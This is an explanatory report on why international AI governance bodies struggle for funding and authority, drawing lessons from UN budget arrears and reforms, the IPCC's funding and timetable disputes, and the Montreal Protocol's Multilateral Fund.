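# Why international AI governance bodies struggle to secure resources and authority: lessons from the UN and other multilateral institutions

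## How international bodies get money and authority

International AI governance bodies are the panels, forums and organisations through which governments study artificial intelligence together, discuss it, or try to agree on rules for it. Governments have set up several since 2020. In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly, in which all 193 member states have a vote, created the two most prominent UN bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue), an annual meeting of governments and others. Much older international bodies deal with climate, the ozone layer, nuclear material, weapons and disease.

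Governments now speak about AI at the UN far more than they did a few years ago, yet most of the bodies they have created for it have little money, and none can compel a state or a company to do anything. This is partly because the wider UN system is short of money and authority. In October 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the General Assembly's budget committee that the need for the UN had never been greater, and in the same presentation he proposed cutting its budget for the next year by $40.8 million, according to Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026).

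### Who pays, and on what terms

An assessed contribution is a payment that members legally owe an organisation, divided among them by an agreed scale. Every three years, UN members approve a scale for the regular budget, which is based on gross national income and other economic data, according to *United Nations Issues* (2026), a briefing by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress. The current scale puts the United States at 22%, China at 20% and Japan at 6.9%, so these three countries owe almost half of the total. Assessed contributions suit permanent work because a secretariat, the permanent staff of an international body, can hire people for several years if it knows what income to expect. It can also publish something that annoys a member without giving that member a lawful reason to stop paying.

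A voluntary contribution is money that a government or other donor chooses to give and may stop giving. The UN Children's Fund, the UN Development Program and the World Food Program all depend on such contributions. They let willing donors start something without waiting for 193 governments to agree on a budget, but income can change from year to year with the politics of a few governments. Human Rights Watch (2026) reported that the United States, after a review of foreign aid that began in January 2025, had ended the vast majority of its voluntary contributions to UN agencies and programmes.

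Earmarked funding is a voluntary contribution that may be spent only on what the donor names. Donors often put it in a trust fund, a separate account for one body or purpose. They have a legitimate reason to earmark, since they answer to their own taxpayers and want to show results. But donors, rather than the body's governing board, then choose what work the money funds. A body can have a large earmarked income and still be unable to pay for the task its members collectively rank first.

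Assessed funding therefore looks like the safest of these arrangements, but national legislatures still have to approve the payments. In 1994 the US Congress capped the American share of UN peacekeeping costs at 25%, but the UN assesses the United States at 26.15%. On the 2025–26 peacekeeping budget of $5.4 billion, the difference is about $62 million. Even if the United States pays the full amount the cap allows, that difference becomes arrears (assessed contributions that are due and unpaid).

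### What a body can make others do

Money pays for staff and meetings, but a body's authority determines whether anyone has to act on the results. Authority comes in several forms that people often confuse.

The strongest form of authority is the power to make decisions that members have a legal duty to follow. The UN Security Council can make such decisions in matters of peace and security. The General Assembly mostly makes recommendations, but its budget decisions are an important exception because every member legally owes the dues it sets.

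Inspection is a different power, in which inspectors enter a site, take measurements and compare them with a state's records, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with nuclear material. States must first agree to admit inspectors, but this agreement can give the agency delegated authority, the power to act without each member's consent to each step.

Agenda-setting, a softer form of authority, is easy to underrate. It means deciding which subjects governments discuss, in what order and from whose draft. A secretariat that writes the first version of a text, or a country that hosts a summit, can shape the outcome without any right to impose it.

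A body can also gain authority when governments accept its expertise. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research, cannot order governments to cut emissions, so its influence depends on their treating its findings as the common starting point for negotiation. A resolution cannot give a new body this kind of authority, and a body can lose it if governments come to see its experts as partisan.

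Governments have reason to limit the powers they give international bodies, because a state that accepts binding decisions or foreign inspectors gives up some control over its own affairs to officials its voters cannot remove. Supporters of stronger bodies reply that some agreements are worth little unless members can check on one another, and that each state gains control over other members' conduct in return. Which argument is stronger depends on the body's task, since inspection adds much more to a body that limits weapons than to one that summarises research.

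### Counting what commitment costs

Political commitment here means the sacrifices governments make to sustain a body, such as paying for it, accepting its rules or sending senior officials. Giving a speech in favour of cooperation takes almost no sacrifice, and neither does voting for a new panel that brings no new dues. The measure is rough, since a sum that is trivial for Germany may be a real sacrifice for Malawi, and a government may readily accept a rule it already follows. Still, it helps distinguish countries that fund a body from those that only speak in favour of it.

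The institutions worth comparing with the AI bodies fall into three classes. A science panel, such as the IPCC or the UN's new Panel, assesses existing research for governments. A treaty regime is a binding agreement together with the institutions that carry it out. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances and the Biological Weapons Convention are examples, though their funding and staffing differ greatly. In a voluntary initiative, states or companies cooperate without legal obligation, as they have at the AI summits held since 2023. A body's class does not determine how it is funded, since a treaty regime may rely partly on donations and a voluntary initiative may have steady donors.

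### A budget of $3.45 billion and no cash

The UN's regular budget pays for its core administration, including the Secretariat that supports the new AI bodies. It is a strong test of assessed funding because nearly every country has accepted a treaty obligation to contribute.

For 2026 the General Assembly approved $3.45 billion. The US share is simple to work out:

0.22 × $3,450 million ≈ $759 million

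The same calculation puts China's bill at about $690 million. The actual bills differ somewhat. An Associated Press story in Newsday put the American bill for 2026 at $767 million, and The Hitavada's *‘UN risks going broke by Aug end’* (2026) put China's at about $635 million. Tax probably accounts for much of the difference, because countries that do not tax UN staff's earnings receive a credit (Pew Research Center, 2025), and the United States taxes its citizens' UN earnings.

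The United States owed $1.31 billion in arrears to the UN's regular budget on 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. That is 38% of the budget for one year and about 1.7 times the yearly US bill. Some of this debt is routine, because the US and UN fiscal years differ and American money tends to arrive late even in good years. Most of it is not routine, because the United States paid the UN nothing in 2025, according to the Associated Press in The Pioneer's *US to pay $850 million of $5 billion owed to United Nations* (2026).

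When the General Assembly approves a budget, it permits the Secretariat to spend up to a certain amount and fixes what each member owes. The Secretariat then invoices members, who should pay within 30 days, but many do not. By 18 August 2026 only 129 of the 193 members had paid in full, and China, the second-largest contributor, had not, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *US plans $725 million payment towards large UN debt*. Salaries are still due every month, and the UN can draw on reserves, from which it borrowed a record $607 million in 2024. Once those are gone, it can only delay programmes, freeze hiring and wait for members to pay. In October 2025 Singapore's delegate, speaking for the countries of South-East Asia, told a United Nations budget meeting that the organisation was operating at only 83% of its approved budget.

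Such shortfalls had recurred for nearly a decade and continued after the Assembly's budget reforms of 2019 and 2022, according to another Congressional Research Service briefing. By the end of 2025, unpaid assessments had reached a record $1.6 billion, and in January 2026 Guterres warned member states that the UN faced "imminent financial collapse".

The UN first responded by cutting its budget and staff. The 2026 budget was $270 million below that of 2025, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, and the UN abolished about 2,900 posts on 1 January. Critics who see duplicated mandates and too many offices have wanted such large cuts for years. But if the aim is to make payroll, the UN needs members to pay what they owe. Navarro (2026), writing as a financial controller in *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs*, points out that a smaller budget lowers what members owe but does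 nothing to make them pay it. The American arrears alone were nearly five times the year's saving.

### The rule that returned money the UN never had

An accounting rule about 75 years old made the shortage worse. At the end of each budget period, the UN had to credit unspent funds against its members' future dues. "Unspent" meant the difference between the budget and actual spending, whatever the reason.

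Suppose an organisation has a budget of $100 million, but its members pay only $80 million, so it spends only $80 million. On paper it has $20 million left over, which the old rule required it to credit to its members, including those who had not paid. If the next budget is also $100 million, it bills members only $80 million after the credit. If a fifth of that goes unpaid, it collects $64 million. Non-payment in one budget period therefore reduces income in the next. Guterres called this a "race to bankruptcy" at a United Nations budget meeting in October 2025.

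On 30 June 2026 the General Assembly changed the rule for a four-year trial. Under the UN General Assembly's *Credit-return methodology* (2026), the UN no longer returns the part of the paper surplus that exists only because members failed to pay. In the invented case, the credit would be zero and the next invoices would total $100 million. The UN still returns unspent balances backed by cash received for that year's dues, income above the budgeted amount, and money set aside for earlier commitments that it later cancelled. If members later settle old debts and the receipts exceed the year's assessment, the UN returns the excess. If a member is in arrears, the UN applies its credits to that debt rather than to new dues.

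Chandramouli Ramanathan, the UN's controller, said that the Secretariat would have had to return $1.5 billion within twelve months, and that the change cut this to about $320 million, according to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee Approves Landmark Decision to Ease UN’s Chronic Liquidity Crisis*. The decision is also a fair example of political commitment, because members who had paid in full gave up credits they would have received under the old rule. They agreed to this by consensus, after what Japan's delegate described as several nights in the basement.

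But the resolution brought in no new money. The day after the vote, Ramanathan said the regular budget had no cash beyond August, according to Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026). Russia's delegate had made a similar point in the committee, adding that some states cannot pay because sanctions block their bank transfers. The resolution treats those states separately in the accounts.

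### What the United States has paid, and what it has left

The UN kept going through the autumn because the United States decided to pay $725 million to its regular budget. The State Department notified Congress of the planned payment on 4 August 2026 and gave no public reason for it. *India voices concern over UN's liquidity situation in 2026* (The New Indian Express, 2026) confirmed that the money arrived in September, together with $102 million for peacekeeping. According to Navarro, China has also since paid its regular dues in full.

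In February 2026 the UN put the US debt to its regular budget at $2.196 billion, including the bill for 2026. The United States paid $160 million that month and $725 million in September. That left $1.311 billion, which matches the Congressional Research Service's figure for the end of September. The payments came to more than a full year's dues, but the United States still owed roughly nine-tenths of all unpaid contributions to the regular budget. It owed a further $2.95 billion for peacekeeping. The US government disputes the UN's total and says it owes much less.

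The UN has one formal penalty for such debts. Under Article 19 of its Charter, a member whose arrears reach two years' worth of dues loses its vote in the General Assembly, although the Assembly can allow exceptions. Eugene Chen, a former UN official, told Reuters in August that the United States would probably lose its vote in January 2027 unless it paid more than the planned $725 million. This might not put much pressure on the United States. As a permanent member of the Security Council, it would keep its veto there, and a government with a low opinion of the Assembly may not care much about losing its vote in it.

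American officials have, with some reason, tied payment to reform. A country that pays 22% of a budget has one vote among 193 on how to spend it, so withholding may be its most effective way to be heard. Schaefer (2026) discussed this use of American money before a House subcommittee in April 2026, in *Leveraging US Funding and Influence for Reform in the United Nations*. The UN did make deep cuts while the money was missing. Its spokesman replied that dues are treaty obligations and no member may attach conditions to them, according to China Daily's *UN tells US assessed dues are not up for negotiation* (2026). If each large contributor could set its own terms, assessed funding would in effect become voluntary. Navarro adds the practical objection that a government with a complaint can state which sums it is withholding and why. The United States has done this for about $153 million in what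 it calls "policy-based withholdings", including money for the Human Rights Council, which is about 4% of what the UN said it was owed in May.

Governments can also leave a body altogether. On 7 January 2026 President Trump instructed US agencies to stop taking part in or funding 66 international organisations, 31 of them UN entities, that he judged contrary to American interests, security, prosperity or sovereignty. The list included UN Women, the UN Conference on Trade and Development, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change and the IPCC. The US had decided earlier to leave the World Health Organization. A government that has left a body owes it no future dues, whereas one in arrears still recognises its debt and may pay later, as the US did in September.

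*What Is the U.S. Posture Toward the United Nations?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the administration's 2026 budget request eliminated voluntary contributions to a wide range of UN agencies but signalled that it meant to fund five organisations: the International Atomic Energy Agency, the International Telecommunication Union, the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, and the agencies for civil aviation and shipping. All five do technical work on which American security or commerce depends, such as inspecting nuclear and chemical sites or setting the standards that let aircraft and ships cross borders. A budget request states an intention and proves little about motive, but this one suggests that even a government hostile to much of the UN system will pay for a body whose particular services it wants.

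## The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) founded the IPCC in 1988 to tell governments what scientists know about climate change. Hundreds of scientists read and summarise published studies for the IPCC, which does no research of its own. Governments use the results to plan at home and to negotiate with one another. The IPCC spent only 6.9 million Swiss francs in 2025, equal to about a quarter of one per cent of the UN's regular budget. Even so, its reports have become the standard account of climate science in international talks, and in 2007 it shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Al Gore, the former US vice-president.

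From 1986, scientists gave advice on climate change through the small Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, which had no government members, but the group faded once the IPCC began work. The IPCC's members are 195 governments, which take part in almost every stage of its work.

### From outline to approved summary

An assessment takes five to seven years. Member governments begin by electing a chair and a Bureau, the group of scientists who lead the work. In July 2023 they elected Jim Skea, a British energy researcher, to chair the seventh assessment. Governments also decide which reports to commission. They meet in a plenary and make most decisions by consensus. Three working groups write the main volumes, which cover the physical science of climate change, its impacts and how people can adapt, and ways to cut emissions. A synthesis report then combines their findings.

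Governments next agree an outline for each volume, which fixes its chapters before writing begins. They did this for the seventh assessment in Hangzhou, China, in February 2025, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026). The Bulletin is an IISD service whose reporters attend the closed sessions. Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors, and the Bureau chooses among the nominees. The IPCC does not pay the authors, who continue to receive salaries from their universities and institutes. Their governments usually cover their travel, and the IPCC covers travel for those from developing countries.

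Drafts go through three rounds of review. Experts comment in the first round, experts and governments in the second, and governments alone in the third.

The last step is the summary for policymakers, a few dozen pages that many officials read instead of the full volume. Delegates and authors meet for a week or more to go through it line by line. A sentence normally stays only if no government still objects to it, and the authors check each proposed change against the underlying chapters. Governments accept the full volume, which can run to thousands of pages, as a whole rather than line by line.

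### What approval buys and what it costs

A government that has approved a sentence in an IPCC report cannot easily call it biased later. If its negotiator rejects a finding in climate talks, others can point out that its own delegates agreed to the wording. QUNO's *Friends World Committee for Consultation (FWCC) representation* (2025), written by Quaker observers at the IPCC, says that adoption by governments establishes "a line of accountability". Jessica Templeton, who leads the Bulletin's team, told Inside Climate News in *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch* that vetting by every member country gives the reports a credibility that policymakers find very useful. The UN's AI Panel publishes without such approval, so governments remain freer to dismiss its findings.

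The same procedure lets governments weaken the text. In April 2014, delegates meeting in Berlin to approve the summary on cutting emissions removed graphs that sorted countries by income and showed how each group's emissions had grown. They also cut most of a passage on international cooperation. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped lead the chapter that the passage summarized, complained publicly that the process had built political credibility at the expense of scientific integrity. The graphs remained in the full report, which far fewer officials read.

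Governments also apply pressure long before a summary reaches them. In March 2026 Saudi Arabia, with India's support, asked the physical science group to delete an annex from a progress report. The annex contained the proceedings of a workshop on tipping points, which are abrupt changes in the climate that may be hard to reverse. Saudi Arabia argued that the IPCC had never approved the workshop and that the workshop's recommendations amounted to instructions to authors. France disliked the annex too but opposed deleting it. Skea said that nobody was asking governments to approve the report and that a deletion would reduce transparency. The plenary moved on without formally taking note of the report. The objection failed, but it took up time at a four-day meeting with much else to settle.

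### The 2010 review

Line-by-line approval does not cover the chapters, and in 2010 a mistake in one of them forced the IPCC to accept an outside review. The fourth assessment, published in 2007, included a badly wrong claim, taken from a campaign group's report, that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The IPCC admitted the error in January 2010, when critics were already attacking climate scientists over emails hacked from a British university. The UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair then asked the InterAcademy Council, an association of national science academies, to examine how the IPCC worked.

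In its August 2010 report, the council judged the assessment process successful overall but thought the management too weak for such a large job. It also criticised authors who had expressed high confidence based on little evidence. It recommended creating an executive committee to act between plenaries, adopting a conflict-of-interest policy, and limiting the chair to one assessment. It also recommended clearer rules for how authors describe uncertainty and use sources outside scientific journals. It wanted governments to send written comments on a draft summary before the approval session, so that delegates would have less to argue about there.

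The IPCC adopted much of what the council recommended over the next two years, although it kept an appointed secretary instead of the elected executive director the council wanted. Some of the changes still work. In February 2026, the conflict-of-interest committee reviewed Bureau members' declarations and found no conflicts. The executive committee is more contentious, and India complained in March 2026 that the committee had disregarded its proposals on the timetable. The reforms did not change the consensus rule or the dependence on voluntary contributions, which cause most of the IPCC's present difficulties.

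### A dispute over ten months

Governments have failed at six plenaries in a row since January 2024 to decide when to publish the three main volumes of the seventh assessment, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the October 2026 meeting. The IPCC has never had such a delay before. It arose because the Paris Agreement of 2015 requires governments to assess their collective progress on climate change in a regular "global stocktake", the next of which ends in late 2028.

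Many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want all three volumes out in time for it (Basu, 2026, *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*). Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted, arguing that a longer schedule would protect scientific rigour, ease the work of reviewing drafts and let more countries take part.

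By October 2026, delegates had narrowed the choice to four schedules, listed in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026). Under all four, the physical science volume would come out in April or May 2028. Under two, all three volumes would be out by October 2028. Under the slowest, the volume on impacts would come out in April 2029 and the volume on cutting emissions in July 2029. After nearly three years of talks, governments were still choosing between schedules that differed by at most ten months for any one volume.

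Supporters of the faster and slower schedules both have real arguments. The technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028, and even on the fastest schedule only one volume would appear before then. Ministers could still use the others at the summit that closes the stocktake. The Bureau selected the authors only in August 2025, and a small ministry in a poor country may struggle to review several long drafts in succession. India adds that fitting this assessment to the stocktake would solve the problem only once, because no main volume of the next assessment could be ready for the 2033 stocktake. The Netherlands replied in March 2026 that publishing after the stocktake would make the reports much less relevant to policy. Many of the small island states that want the faster schedule also have tiny delegations, which weakens the claim that developing countries need a slower one.

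The dispute has spread to routine business. Some governments refused to approve the agenda of the March 2026 plenary until the others agreed to discuss the timetable. The plenary also failed to approve the minutes of its three previous sessions, because Germany and France wanted them to show which country had said what, while Saudi Arabia and India objected to recording how many countries had taken each side.

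### Running down the reserve

The IPCC is funded by voluntary contributions to a trust fund. It spends most of the money on bringing delegates and scientists from developing countries to its meetings. The fund does not cover the full cost of an assessment, since WMO and UNEP provide the two senior posts in the secretariat and a dozen governments support the offices that assist the working groups. The authors' unpaid time is probably worth more than the fund and this other support combined.

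In 2025 contributions came to CHF 3.8 million against spending of CHF 6.9 million, and the fund's cash fell from CHF 17.8 million to CHF 14.7 million. These figures come from IPCC (2026), a paper that the secretariat prepared for the March plenary in Bangkok. It also contains projections for the rest of the seventh assessment. If contributions stay at the 2025 level and the IPCC spends what it plans to, the cash runs down as follows, in millions of Swiss francs:

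| Year | Cash at start | Contributions | Planned spending | Cash at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 14.7 | 3.8 | 8.8 | 9.7 |
| 2027 | 9.7 | 3.8 | 9.8 | 3.7 |
| 2028 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 7.6 | −0.1 |
| 2029 | −0.1 | 3.8 | 6.7 | −3.0 |

The IPCC's money runs out at the end of 2028, a year before it expects to finish the synthesis report. Its balance already drops below CHF 5 million in the second half of 2027, and the secretariat wants to keep that much in reserve so that it can close the organisation in an orderly way if it must. To complete the assessment as planned and keep that reserve, the IPCC needs at least CHF 5.8 million a year, CHF 2 million more than it received in 2025.

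Skea took a calmer view after the Bangkok meeting. He told Inside Climate News that there should be enough money to finish the planned reports through 2029, and that the risk lay in some of the worst cases. "This is not big money," he said, adding that he had no "existential angst" at the moment. But his worst case is what happens if donors keep giving what they gave in 2025 and the IPCC doesn't cut spending, so his optimism depended on donors giving more or the IPCC doing less.

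South Korea promised to double its contribution, and Sweden promised to raise its own by 150%. By mid-2025 they had paid CHF 87,100 and CHF 107,000 respectively for that year. Based on those payments, the increases would bring in about CHF 250,000, an eighth of the missing CHF 2 million.

The IPCC could also avoid a shortfall by cutting costs. If it held every meeting online from 2027 and stopped translating and printing its reports, contributions of CHF 3.8 million a year would be enough, and the fund would hold CHF 12.5 million at the end of 2029. But these cuts would make it harder for poorer countries to take part. Supporting their participation is the fund's main purpose, and the IPCC's claim to speak for the whole world depends largely on it.

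In June 2026 the IPCC's deputy secretary, Ermira Fida, told a UN climate meeting in Bonn that only 19% of the year's approved budget had arrived, according to PINA, a Pacific news service. This is less alarming than it sounds, because donors paid more than two-thirds of the 2025 total in the second half of that year. On planned spending of CHF 8.8 million, 19% is about CHF 1.7 million, which is more than the IPCC had received by the end of June 2025 but still far too little to stop the reserve from shrinking.

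### Who has paid

The United States has been by far the IPCC's largest donor. IPCC (2025), a budget paper for the plenary in Lima, lists every cash contribution since 1989. By June 2025 the US had given CHF 53.4 million of the CHF 177.2 million total, or 30%. The European Union came next with CHF 12.6 million, just ahead of the secretariat of the UN climate treaty.

The US previously stopped contributing to the IPCC during President Trump's first term, going from about CHF 2 million in 2016 to nothing in 2017. Other donors made up the loss. France pledged CHF 4.7 million in 2018 and paid it over four years. This time the US gave CHF 1.4 million in 2024 and nothing in 2025, which accounts for nearly all of the fall in contributions from CHF 5.3 million to CHF 3.8 million.

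But contributions began to decline before the US stopped paying. They fell from CHF 8.8 million in 2023 to CHF 5.3 million in 2024, even though the US gave slightly more in 2024. Most of the drop came from the European Union, whose recorded contribution went from CHF 3.1 million to CHF 40,000. The accounts record some multi-year pledges all at once, so a single year's figure can be misleading, but the IPCC relies on a few donors whose payments vary widely.

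The countries that most want a later timetable have given very little cash. Since 1989 Russia has contributed CHF 300,000, China CHF 285,000, Kenya CHF 27,000 and Saudi Arabia CHF 16,500, and India does not appear on the list of contributors. Together that is less than half of one per cent of the total, though China also gives support in kind. Under the consensus rule, a country's power to block a decision does not depend on what it pays. Many members see this as essential to a body that claims to represent everyone, but it means that donors cannot end a deadlock by giving more money.

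In March 2026 the Netherlands suggested that members use the UN's scale of assessments as a guide to what each should give. For the CHF 8.8 million of spending planned for 2026, the scale would put the American share at about CHF 1.9 million and the Chinese share at about CHF 1.8 million. China gave CHF 18,000 in 2024, about a hundredth of its share under the scale. Contributions would remain voluntary, and the arrears described earlier suggest that even a binding scale would not guarantee payment.

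### The American withdrawal

In January 2026, President Trump told US agencies to leave 66 organisations, including the IPCC. The agencies had little to do, because the IPCC is a science panel without a treaty and so has no exit procedure. Any member of the UN or WMO may take part, and the IPCC responded that participation is voluntary and free "with or without a formal announcement".

In practice the US government had left a year earlier. It missed a plenary for the first time in early 2025, in Hangzhou, and then missed the one in Lima that October, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the withdrawal. NASA, the US space agency, ended its contract for the office that supported the working group on cutting emissions. The government nominated no authors, but 55 people at American institutions are writing for the seventh assessment because scientists can join through other channels. A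 group of US universities has been raising money for their travel.

The science has therefore suffered less than the political process of approving it. American researchers still contribute, but no American delegate will take part when governments approve the summaries. A future administration could reject a finding without having to explain why American officials had agreed to it, and the approval procedure would lose much of its value for the world's second-largest emitter.

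### From Addis Ababa to a partial budget

Governments meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026 had to settle the timetable and the budget for 2027. The two had become hard to separate because a budget pays for particular meetings in a particular year, and so tends to favour one schedule over another. After five days, Skea suspended the session without a decision on either.

This mattered more than the state of the reserve, because without an approved budget the secretariat may not spend even the money it has, as the Chilean delegate Fabrice Lambert pointed out in a post quoted in Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the December session. Governments resumed the talks online on 1 December and agreed a partial budget early on 4 December. Skea, who had felt no existential angst in March, now called the situation "existential" and the outcome a "severe compromise". In *ONU aprueba presupuesto para informes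 climáticos, pero mantiene disputa sobre fechas*, the Costa Rican newspaper La Nación put the budget at $11.7 million, well over twice what donors gave in 2025. Approval only permits the IPCC to spend this money, which still has to come from donors or the reserve.

The IPCC announced in a press release that work on all planned reports could continue. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical science group, called the announcement "misleading" because the work would continue under very difficult conditions, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

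Meeting online also showed how a cheaper IPCC might limit participation. More than 30 African countries had warned about unreliable electricity and internet connections, and a negotiator from Chad told Carbon Brief that fewer than ten had managed to take part.

Governments postponed the decision on the timetable to their next plenary, in Singapore in March 2027. Skea had said in April 2026 that all three volumes could appear by the end of 2028 only if governments agreed a schedule before the end of 2026. If he was right, the countries that wanted a later date will get one, although the plenary never decided in their favour.

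### Two later panels

Governments copied much of this design in 2012 when they created the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), which assesses research on species and ecosystems. Like the IPCC, IPBES has a plenary of governments that decides what to assess and approves each summary for policymakers line by line, and it relies on a trust fund of voluntary contributions. The US announced its departure from both bodies on the same day.

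The newest panel of this kind covers chemicals, waste and pollution. Governments agreed to create it in June 2025 in Punta del Este, Uruguay, after three years of negotiation. UNEP provides its secretariat, donors finance its trust fund, and governments control its work programme through a plenary. Governments kept close control of what both this panel and the IPCC study, but did not agree to assessed contributions, which would have obliged them to pay for the work, despite the IPCC's long record and the financial trouble it was already having.

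### Design or demand

One account attributes the IPCC's influence to its procedure. Governments agree on the outline, read the drafts and approve the summary, so they find the result hard to reject. The Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases fits this account, since few governments felt bound by its advice even though its members were experts.

The other explanation is that climate negotiators have needed the IPCC's reports for more than thirty years. The first assessment appeared in 1990, just as governments were preparing to negotiate the climate treaty they adopted in 1992. When they concluded the Paris Agreement, they asked the IPCC for a report on warming of 1.5°C, which it delivered in 2018. Countries also count their emissions using the IPCC's methods, and the treaty's secretariat has given the trust fund CHF 12.5 million, more than any single government except the US.

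The negotiations probably explain more of the IPCC's influence than line-by-line approval does. The scientific panels that advise governments on the ozone layer have had great influence without such approval, because governments rely on their findings when revising the rules of the ozone treaty. Approval may still matter more for climate change, where acting on a finding costs far more and more governments have reason to dispute it.

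The timetable dispute also suggests that governments expect the reports to be used, since they have spent three years arguing about ten months in the schedule. China and Saudi Arabia object that the stocktake is only one use of the reports, and Burundi's delegate noted in March 2026 that vulnerable countries may base their climate adaptation plans on them. Those other uses are real, but none has a deadline in 2028, and governments have been fighting over that deadline.

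This influence has not brought the IPCC a secure income. Negotiators benefit from the reports whether or not their own government has paid for them, so each government can leave others to pay. Mike Hulme, a University of Cambridge geographer who has studied the IPCC for years, told Inside Climate News that five or six countries could fill the gap left by the US with less than half a million dollars each. By early December 2026 they had not done so.

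## The Montreal Protocol and its fund

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty to phase out the production and use of chemicals that destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere, where it absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Every UN member state has joined, and parties have phased out 99.5% of these chemicals, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's permanent office. MOPAN, a network of donor governments that assesses international bodies, expects the ozone layer to return to its pre-1980 level by mid-century if countries carry out the treaty in full. The IPCC depends on voluntary contributions from a few donors, whereas the parties to the Montreal Protocol have accepted binding cuts, and the richer parties have agreed every three years on a sum to help the poorer ones comply.

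The treaty began with modest targets, no fund and a minority of its eventual members. The 1987 text required developed countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, by the end of the 1990s. It also froze their use of halons, which are used to put out fires.

### How the parts fit together

Parties can tighten the treaty by amendment or adjustment. They need an amendment to add a new chemical, and it binds only the countries that ratify it. They can speed up cuts in a chemical the treaty already covers through an adjustment, which binds every party automatically, even one that opposed it. An adjustment requires a two-thirds majority that includes most of the developing and most of the developed countries voting. This is full delegated authority, although the parties have so far always decided by consensus. In London in 1990 they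 replaced the planned halving of CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996.

The treaty also restricts trade with countries that have not joined. From 1990 parties could not import CFCs or halons from these countries, and from 1993 they could not export to them. The bans later extended to products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. A country outside the treaty could keep trading if it showed that it was making the same cuts as parties.

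Developing countries that used little of the chemicals per person had ten extra years to comply, and could increase their use in the meantime. According to edie's *Developing countries begin freeze on CFCs*, they needed the time to find money and introduce new technology. Few of them thought this was enough. LegiStorm's *Operations of the Montreal Protocol Multilateral Fund* (1997), a summary of testimony by the US Congress's audit office, reports that most developed nations agreed to cut in the first few years after 1987 but few developing ones did. China and India, which expected to build refrigerators for hundreds of millions of people, stayed out.

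In London the parties therefore created the Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries' "agreed incremental costs". These are the extra costs that the treaty creates for those countries, as donors and recipients have jointly defined them. The first three-year budget was $160 million, and donors promised up to $80 million more if large countries such as China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

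The schedules, the Fund and the trade restrictions would each have been weaker alone. Tightening the schedules without the Fund would have given poorer countries another reason to stay out of the treaty, and without trade restrictions, factories outside it could have taken over the markets that members gave up when they cut production.

### What the Fund pays for

An Executive Committee of 14 governments, half of them from developing countries, decides what counts as an incremental cost. Its latest rules cover hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced older chemicals in cooling equipment. HFCs do not harm the ozone layer, but they warm the climate strongly, and parties agreed in the 2016 Kigali Amendment to cut them.

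The rates are very specific. Under the rules set out in Multilateral Fund (2025), the committee's report to the parties, a factory making household refrigerators can normally receive up to $13.76 for each kilogram of HFC it stops using. For a factory that uses 100 tonnes a year, the limit would be:

100,000 kg × $13.76 = $1.376 million

This covers new equipment and, for a limited period, higher running costs. Small firms in some industries can get 32% or 40% more per kilogram. A country that uses under 15 tonnes of HFCs a year to service its equipment gets a flat $135,000 for its first 10% cut. It must promise to make that cut without asking for more money, and must report its progress before it receives the next instalment. In mid-2026 the committee approved $111.3 million for work in 93 countries and two wider programmes, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Landmark decisions define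 the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026).

Donors to the Montreal Protocol's fund can find out which factory their money converted and how many tonnes of a chemical the recipient country phased out. Donors to most international bodies pay for meetings, staff and reports, whose benefits they cannot verify.

### The 2026 replenishment

A replenishment is a scheduled round in which donors pledge money to a fund for a fixed number of years. The latest began in Nairobi in November 2025, when the parties asked their Technology and Economic Assessment Panel to estimate what developing countries would need in 2027–2029. The United States was already arguing that the previous budget had been too high and that the Executive Committee was unlikely to approve much more than half of it, according to *An urgent need to reduce emissions* by EIA, a campaign group that attends the talks.

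In May 2026 the panel estimated the funding need at between $1.282 billion and $1.755 billion, based on the cuts each country had to make and the cost of similar projects. When governments discussed the figures in Bangkok in July, donors including Japan, Canada, the EU and the US wanted estimates based on what countries actually used rather than the maximum the treaty allowed. The panel conceded that it had been optimistic to assume that all 19 developing countries outside the Kigali Amendment would ratify it. China, Indonesia and others wanted the budget to match the panel's findings. Cuba argued that fixed costs are a heavier burden for countries that use little of the chemicals, and the Cook Islands and Samoa noted that Pacific island countries must still do the necessary work however little they use. These exchanges appear in Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026*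 (2026).

The panel then lowered its range slightly, to between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). In Kigali in November, parties settled on $695 million after negotiating into the early hours. Of this, $335 million was left over from earlier rounds and only $360 million was new. The total was 57% of the panel's lowest estimate.

For 2024–2026 the parties had approved a budget of $965 million, the largest in the Fund's history. Every three-year budget between 1994 and 2023 had been between $450 million and $573 million, according to the Multilateral Fund. But about half of the $965 million was also money left over from earlier budgets, mainly because the pandemic had delayed projects. New money therefore fell by about a quarter between the two rounds, while the total fell by 28%.

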